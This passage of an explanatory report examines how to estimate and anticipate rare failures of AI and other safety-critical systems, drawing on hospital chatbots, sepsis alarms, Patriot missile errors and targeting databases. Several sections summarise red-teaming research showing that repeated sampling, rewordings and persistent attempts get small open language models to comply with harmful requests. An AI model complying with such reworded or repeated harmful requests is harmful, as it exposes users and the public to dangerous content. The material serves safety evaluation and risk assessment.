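Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, up to 900 times as many. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very wrong. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

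These results are good for such a hard problem, but most of the tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes less computation than the probability of any harmful answer. The tests also covered a small range compared with real use. Going from 1,000 test queries to one question from each of ChatGPT's 230 million weekly health users would cover more than five orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work over that range, but they did not test it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) has since applied the method to AI agents and trained them so that their worst cases are easier to forecast.

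*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, April 2026) presents a way to measure the chance of a harmful answer using less computation. It first shows why sampling one answer per question is not enough. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers sampled one answer to each, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when they sampled 10,000 answers to each.

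Drawing 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of computation, so the researchers altered the model's internal workings to make harmful answers more common. To correct for this, they gave each harmful answer less weight. If the altered model was 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular answer, that answer counted as one-thousandth of a failure. This gave about the same estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

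Harmless-looking changes of wording can also alter the risk enormously. One request had about a 1 in 8 million chance of getting a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, while the worst of 25 rewordings had a 28% chance. A low risk for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the next person who asks the same thing in different words will get a safe answer.

Angell and colleagues tested only small open models, in single exchanges, and used another model to judge the answers. Their method also requires access to a model's internal workings, so a hospital that rents a commercial model could not use it. The model's developer could use it, and may need to, because OpenAI's simulations of ordinary use become imprecise when a behaviour is rare enough, according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026).

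### What the estimates assume

All these methods assume that future uses will come from the same distribution as past ones. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that even under this assumption, no method of estimating the total probability of unseen outcomes is reliable for every possible distribution. In practice, people also keep changing the conditions of use, so the distribution changes too.

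Hospitals treat different mixes of patients, so an upper bound on the failure rate calculated at one may not apply at another. If only 60 of a hospital's 3,000 uses without a failure involved children, the upper bound for children is 3/60, or 5%, which is 50 times the bound for all patients. A children's hospital that bought the system because of that record should use the 5% bound.

Strictly, the count of clean uses restarts each time the developer updates the model, because a correction can introduce a fault worse than the old one. If a hospital uses a system 500 times a month and the developer changes it every month, no version will have more than 500 clean uses, and the bound will never fall below 0.6%. The hospital could carry over some of the old record if it had evidence that the change was small.

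Trials are often less independent than they look. If all 64 emergency responses in Mount Sinai's main test of ChatGPT Health had been correct, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of about 5% for the failure rate in emergencies. But the responses came from only two scenarios. If the chatbot always treated a scenario the same way, the test would have contained only two independent trials, and two successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 78%. Uses of one model in different hospitals are not independent either, since they can share a common-cause failure.

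An enemy can break the assumption that the inputs met in use will resemble those in the test. If one image in a million fools a targeting system, a test on 3,000 random images has a 99.7% chance of finding no fault. But an enemy who discovers a pattern that fools the system can paint it on every roof, and the system will then fail every time. Attackers can also keep trying. By the rule of three, if each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker who makes 3/*p* attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. For a 1 in 10,000 chance per attempt, that takes 30,000 attempts, which a program can make automatically.

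### In a hospital and in a war

The rule of three works fairly well when a hospital tests one version of a tool on its own patients and checks the outcomes. Hospitals also seldom need aviation's level of reliability. Littlewood and Strigini observed that surgeons make mistakes often enough that even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk in some operations. To show that a tool makes a particular dangerous error in less than 1% of cases, staff would need about 300 checked cases without that error, which a busy department could collect in weeks.

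If staff report incidents consistently, a hospital can use Good–Turing for a rough estimate of the chance that the next report will be of a new kind. The method uses proportions of reports, so it does not require the number of operations or patients, which nobody outside the companies had for TruDi. But it only applies to reports, and people may report strange incidents more readily than familiar ones. Drug regulators' guidance similarly advises against using voluntary reports to work out how common a side effect is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Forecasts from elicitation probabilities could help the developer of a medical chatbot, since most patients are not trying to trick it. With errors of a factor of ten or more, though, they are better for deciding what to fix first than for declaring a product safe.

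In war, the estimates work best for mistakes that nobody is trying to cause, such as mistaking a friendly aircraft for a missile. Most of Patriot's alarms in Iraq would have been false if its software mistook more than one friendly flight in 4,600 for a missile. To show that the rate was lower, the Army would have needed about 13,800 friendly flights without a mistake. It could have run the software on recorded air traffic, with no missiles loaded. This test would have missed some wartime conditions, such as the Tornado's broken identification equipment, but it might well have exposed the overly broad missile criteria.

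Old database entries pose a similar problem. Before the attack on Iran, officers could have picked 300 targets at random and checked each against recent images. If all 300 labels were right, no more than about 1% of the list was likely to be out of date. The check could have revealed a bad database, but even if it found no errors, a list of 1,000 targets could still have included up to about ten wrong ones, so the whole list would not have been safe to strike.

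None of these estimates holds when an enemy chooses the input. Good–Turing also fails, because an enemy may hold back a new attack until it matters most, in which case past incidents give no clue to when it will appear. Jones and colleagues come closest to handling this problem by forecasting the worst query instead of the average one, but they assumed that attackers do not adapt to the model.

A skilled attack that fails is stronger evidence of safety than a clean answer to a random prompt. Kaur imagines a method that would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and only 10% of safe ones. A single failure of that method multiplies the odds that a system is safe by nine. It would take about 4,400 clean answers to random prompts to shift the odds as much, if the unsafe system misbehaves once in 1,000 prompts and the safe one half as often. It is hard to know that a method is that good, because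 an army can measure its own testers only against weaknesses it has already found, and an enemy may think of a new attack.

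## Imagining failures, rehearsing them and learning from near misses

Statistical estimates need a long record, though the record need not include any failures. An organisation that has had one disaster, or none, has to learn more from less evidence. March and colleagues described three ways to do this: studying a single event in much more detail than usual, interpreting it in several ways, and studying near misses and hypothetical events.

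Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) similarly advises aviation companies to treat a unique event as a detailed story rather than a single data point. Nobody can estimate a rate from one event such as the Minab strike, but the story of the strike contains at least three separate faults: an analyst's note in a tool with no link to the target database, an optional vetting step, and staff who thought the software checked for old intelligence. Another armed force could immediately look for each of these faults in its own system.

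But people can describe an event in the way that suits them. For example, US Central Command blamed British equipment for the Tornado shooting, while the British board also found several other causes. March and colleagues point out that an organisation has to agree on what happened as well as get it right, and the version everyone can accept may not be true.

Insurers have a formal method for imagining how past events could have gone differently. Woo (2021), in *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis*, looks for small changes that would have turned an actual event into a disaster. In 2003, for example, an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked on to the aircraft, and nobody was hurt. If soldiers had been standing beside the radar, or if the battery had fired first, Americans would have died. Both changes are plausible, so the incident deserved nearly as much attention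 as a fatal one. An analyst who may change anything can reach any conclusion, so a sensible limit is to change only details that vary from day to day, such as who was on shift.

### Making imagination routine

The sociologist Ron Westrum uses the term "requisite imagination" for the ability to foresee how a design or plan could go wrong. The 9/11 Commission thought government agencies had too little of it, and wanted to find a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination".

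Some officials had imagined something close to the attacks. The Federal Aviation Administration had considered a suicide hijacking but judged it unlikely, because dead hijackers could not bargain for the release of prisoners. A White House official had circulated a scenario in which terrorists loaded a small jet with explosives and flew it into the Capitol. The agencies replied that they could send fighters but would first need rules of engagement from the president, and there was no procedure for getting them. Finding that gap could help only if someone then created a procedure.

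The psychologist Karl Weick suggests that people overlook dangers they would not know how to deal with. In *Sense and Reliability*, an interview with Coutu, he says that American paediatricians and radiologists began to recognise child abuse in the 1960s only after social workers joined their teams. Until then the doctors would not have known what to do about it. If he is right, a hospital's search for faults in its software should include somebody with the authority and skill to fix them.

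### The premortem

The best-known way to make imagination routine is the premortem. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, gives the steps:

1. The team hears the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially any that they would normally be too polite to mention.
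4. Each person in turn, starting with the project manager, reads out one reason until the list is complete.
5. The manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

In one of Klein's examples, a team held a premortem on a project to give algorithms to military planners of air campaigns. A man who had said nothing in a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut, but they had been reluctant to mention it. The premortem gave people a reason to say what they already knew, which is missing when a warning fails to reach the people deciding. A targeting staff told to imagine that it had bombed a school might well have written "the database is out of date", since this was common knowledge.

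The evidence for premortems is weaker than their popularity suggests. Klein writes that imagining an event as having already occurred "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", citing a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. Collins explains in *The premortem* that the experiment did not measure this. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen, but the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

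Later experiments mostly measured confidence. In one that Collins describes, 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found a similar drop among 53 students who assessed a response to a computer security breach. In a second experiment with 43 students, groups lost no more confidence than individuals did. But lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with, and neither experiment showed whether the plans would have worked.

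*How to Catch a Black Swan* reports a more relevant test. The study split 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams used a premortem and the others used ordinary brainstorming. Experts scored the risks without knowing which method had produced them. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. They were also better at finding dangers that people had missed in the real project on which the scenario was based. This is good evidence, though it comes from about 20 teams and a single scenario.

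There is also a little evidence about performance. In timed field exercises, teams of Army cadets committed fewer fouls when they used premortems than when they used a standard military check of the plan, and they took no longer.

A premortem can also produce a long list and little action. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) studied ten teams, which listed an average of 17.8 reasons why their games might fail. Many of the reasons concerned excessive complexity, yet few teams simplified their designs. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies in which a total of 2,345 people predicted sports results or tried to reach personal goals. Premortems reduced overconfidence, but people blamed their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as luck, and did no more to improve their results. These people were thinking about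 their own performance, so a team reviewing a plan may behave differently. But a hospital could easily fill its list with complaints about the software company. It could guard against that by asking for at least one cause that the hospital controls and naming a person to deal with each.

Premortems are popular with organisations that use them regularly. EFCOG, a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and judged the method very favourably. However, the reviewers were assessing their own industry's practice.

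### Red teams and tabletop exercises

In a premortem, the team attacks its own plan, while a red team consists of other people whose job is to attack it. In a tabletop exercise, the people who would deal with an emergency sit together, without touching the real system. A facilitator describes events one at a time, and each participant says what they would do.

In January 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced the results of a red-team exercise in military medicine. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts, working with the agency that runs the US military's hospitals, tested three language models for faults in summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. They recorded more than 800 possible weaknesses and biases, or about four each, so the faults were probably not very hard to find. The office planned to turn the results into benchmark tests for future products. The exercise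 did not show how often the models would fail in ordinary use, or how many of the 800 could hurt a patient.

The US military's most famous red team played the enemy in Millennium Challenge, a huge exercise in 2002. Its commander, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, sent orders by motorcycle messenger so the American side could not intercept them, then sank 16 American ships in a surprise attack with missiles and small boats. The organisers put the ships back in the game and restricted what he could do, and he gave up the command in protest. They had a reasonable excuse, because thousands of real troops were waiting to practise other parts of the plan, but an exercise in which the plan has to succeed can't test it. They could have finished the exercise and still studied the defeat as a separate result.

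A hospital can run a useful tabletop exercise in an hour. The facilitator might say that it is 3 a.m. on a Sunday, and that the sepsis alarm has given every patient a low score since Friday's update. Staff then discuss who would notice and how, who may switch the alarm off, and how night staff would learn that they must check patients without it. If the nurse in charge says she would call the software team, and the software team says nobody answers that phone at weekends, the hospital has found a fault. The exercise does not show how likely the bad update is, and simulated nuclear crises with language models have the same limitation.

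### A near miss as a warning, and as proof of safety

Near misses are more common than disasters, and people can learn from them with less harm. In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses a tool 1,000 times a year. The tool makes a dangerous error once in 100 uses, and nurses catch nine in ten of these errors. In a typical year, the hospital would have nine near misses and one injury.

The nine near misses show that the tool makes dangerous errors, and the hospital can use them to estimate the rate to within a factor of about two. They are poor evidence that the nurses' checks work, even though the nurses caught all nine errors. By the calculation behind the rule of three, nine successes in a row are consistent with missing up to 28% of errors.

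People often treat a near miss as a success. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people, including NASA staff, to judge the manager of a fictional space mission. Some read that the mission succeeded, some that it failed, and some that only luck saved it. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but people judged the lucky manager about as favourably as the successful one. The Army's decision to train Patriot crews less after the close calls of 1991 fits this pattern.

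The way people describe a near miss affects whether they act on it. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin distinguish "resilient" near misses, which seem to show that the system coped, from "vulnerable" ones, in which disaster almost happened. *Categorizing errors in high-reliability organizations* (Kutsch, Siala and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in experiments by Tinsley and others, people were more likely to take corrective action when they saw an event as something that had almost happened. So writing "the nurse caught the wrong dose" may reassure readers, while writing "the patient would have received ten times the dose if the nurse had been on her break" may get the software fixed.

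People can also overreact to near misses. A run of them shows that every use of a system has been more dangerous than people thought, but it does not make the next use more dangerous than the last. Yet according to Sandman (2015), safety specialists tend to think that an accident is "overdue" after several near misses.

### Getting people to report

The model for near-miss reporting is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. It began after TWA Flight 514 crashed near Washington in 1974, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood an ambiguous reply from air traffic control. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, another airline had already had a similar near miss but had warned only its own pilots. AOPA credits the system with hundreds of safety improvements. It is hard to say how much of the fall in aviation's death rate is due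 to the reports, because aircraft and training have improved too.

Hospitals find it harder to learn from near misses. In *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) surveyed nurses at a Chinese hospital. 33% could pick the right definition of a near miss from a list of four. 50.7% said they rarely or never reported near misses, and 4% said they always did. The nurses preferred to fix the immediate problem and carry on, which is understandable on a busy ward but leaves the cause in place.

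Fear of blame discourages people from learning as well as from reporting. After a close call in a flight simulator, novice pilots who were accountable to a supervisor were less likely to think about what they could have done differently. By contrast, Weick tells of an engineer who told Wernher von Braun that he might have caused a short circuit in a missile that went out of control during a test. Von Braun sent him champagne. The engineer was right, and his admission avoided an expensive redesign.

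AI makes near misses easier to collect, because software can record them without waiting for anyone to report them. A hospital could list every case in which a clinician overruled the tool, then check a sample to see who was right. The cases where the clinician was right are near misses. The list would omit errors that nobody caught, so the hospital would still need to compare alerts with diagnoses.

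Even a full set of near-miss reports is useless if nobody acts on it. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided over Washington, killing 67 people. ThinkReliability's *Near Misses are Crystal Balls* describes the warnings in the investigators' data. From 2011 to 2024, helicopters set off a collision alert at least once a month. In 85 cases, aircraft came within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. There was another close call the day before the crash. ThinkReliability sells accident investigations and writes with hindsight, but alerts this frequent were a clear warning at the time.

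*Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (Claims Journal, 2015) describes a study which found that airlines learn from some near misses but neglect others that contain useful information. They are most likely to neglect a risky habit that has never had a bad result. In 2000, a Southwest Airlines jet made a steep, fast approach to Burbank, went through a metal fence at the end of the runway and stopped near a petrol station. The researchers saw this as an example of how a risky practice becomes normal when nothing bad happens. A dispatcher or doctor who has stopped checking the software's advice may be developing the same kind of habit.

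### Were ECRI's warnings right?

Few hospitals have enough near misses of their own to learn from, so many use ECRI's yearly list of health technology hazards. ECRI ranked poor governance of medical AI fifth for 2024. It ranked the risks of AI-enabled health technology first for 2025 and the misuse of AI chatbots first for 2026.

The chatbot warning has held up best. ECRI published it in January 2026, and within weeks the Mount Sinai researchers had found that ChatGPT Health's advice in less obvious emergencies was often not urgent enough. This finding supports the warning but does not fully confirm it, because the researchers used written scenarios and nobody has counted injured patients.

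The governance warning was also right, but both faults were already public when ECRI published its 2024 list. The study of the cost score came out in 2019 and the Michigan study of the sepsis alarm in 2021. The 2025 warning deserves little credit as a prediction because it was broad enough to cover nearly anything that might go wrong, including TruDi's position errors if AI turns out to have caused them.

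The lists are therefore better at publicizing known dangers than at predicting new ones. They are still useful to a small hospital with nobody to read the research. ECRI could make its record easier to judge by adding a few specific forecasts, such as which kinds of device will have AI-related recalls within two years, and later publishing how accurate they were.

### Are some accidents inevitable?

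The sociologist Charles Perrow would doubt that these methods are enough. In his theory of "normal accidents", which Scharre applied to the Patriot shootings, serious accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems, however careful the staff are, because nobody can foresee every way the parts will interact. Extra safety devices can make matters worse, because they add more parts that can interact. For example, an automatic check on a hospital's AI is one more program that can fail, and staff may rely on it.

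Other researchers reply that some organisations run dangerous, complex systems with surprisingly few accidents. Weick's examples include aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants, whose staff watch for small oddities and assume that their information may be wrong. Before shutting down an air supply, for instance, nuclear plant workers walk through the plant to look for valves and pipes added since the blueprints were drawn. The planners of the Minab strike, by contrast, relied on outdated information.

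This disagreement is hard to settle with evidence. A long series of near misses with nuclear weapons could mean that the safeguards worked or that the world was lucky. The false alarm of 1983 fits either explanation. Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable also doesn't specify how often they will happen. He may still be right if careful work reduces disasters from one every ten years to one every 200, but the work would clearly be worth doing.

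Perrow's theory is most useful as advice about design. People who can't foresee every interaction can still loosen the coupling between a system's parts so that a surprise does less harm. Suppose 500 hospitals use the same sepsis model. The maker could send each update to five of them, wait a month, and send it to the rest if nothing looks wrong. A bad update caught in that month would reach only 1% of the hospitals, and the other 495 could learn from a small early failure, which they normally can't do when a shared flaw affects them all at once. The same reasoning supports waiting between approving a target and striking it when the target is a building, but waiting helps much less against a ballistic missile because there is so little time to stop it.

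### Plans that mainly reassure

Another sociologist, Lee Clarke, calls some disaster plans "fantasy documents". When an organisation has no experience of a disaster, such as a huge oil spill or the evacuation of a city after a nuclear attack, it cannot know whether its plan would work. It may write one anyway because having a plan reassures the public, regulators and its own managers that somebody is in control. The Nimrod's safety case provided similar reassurance.

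Weick agrees in part. He thinks most plans are too specific, and that people see the details, assume the plan covers everything and stop looking for signs that it doesn't. But in the same interview he tells the story of a platoon of Hungarian soldiers who were lost in the Alps. One of them found a map in his pocket, and they used it to get out safely. Afterwards they discovered that it was a map of the Pyrenees. Weick takes this to show that even a bad plan can get people moving, and that they learn as they go. The story is weak evidence, though, because soldiers who died following a wrong map could not have reported it.

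A better reply to Clarke is that planners can test some parts of a plan even if the disaster has never happened. Nobody can rehearse the failure of a sepsis model in 500 hospitals at once, but one hospital can switch off the model's alarm on one ward for a night, with extra nurses on duty, and see whether staff notice, whether they know what to do instead, and how many patients they check on time. If nurses don't return to hourly checks as the written plan requires, the hospital should change the plan or hire more nurses.
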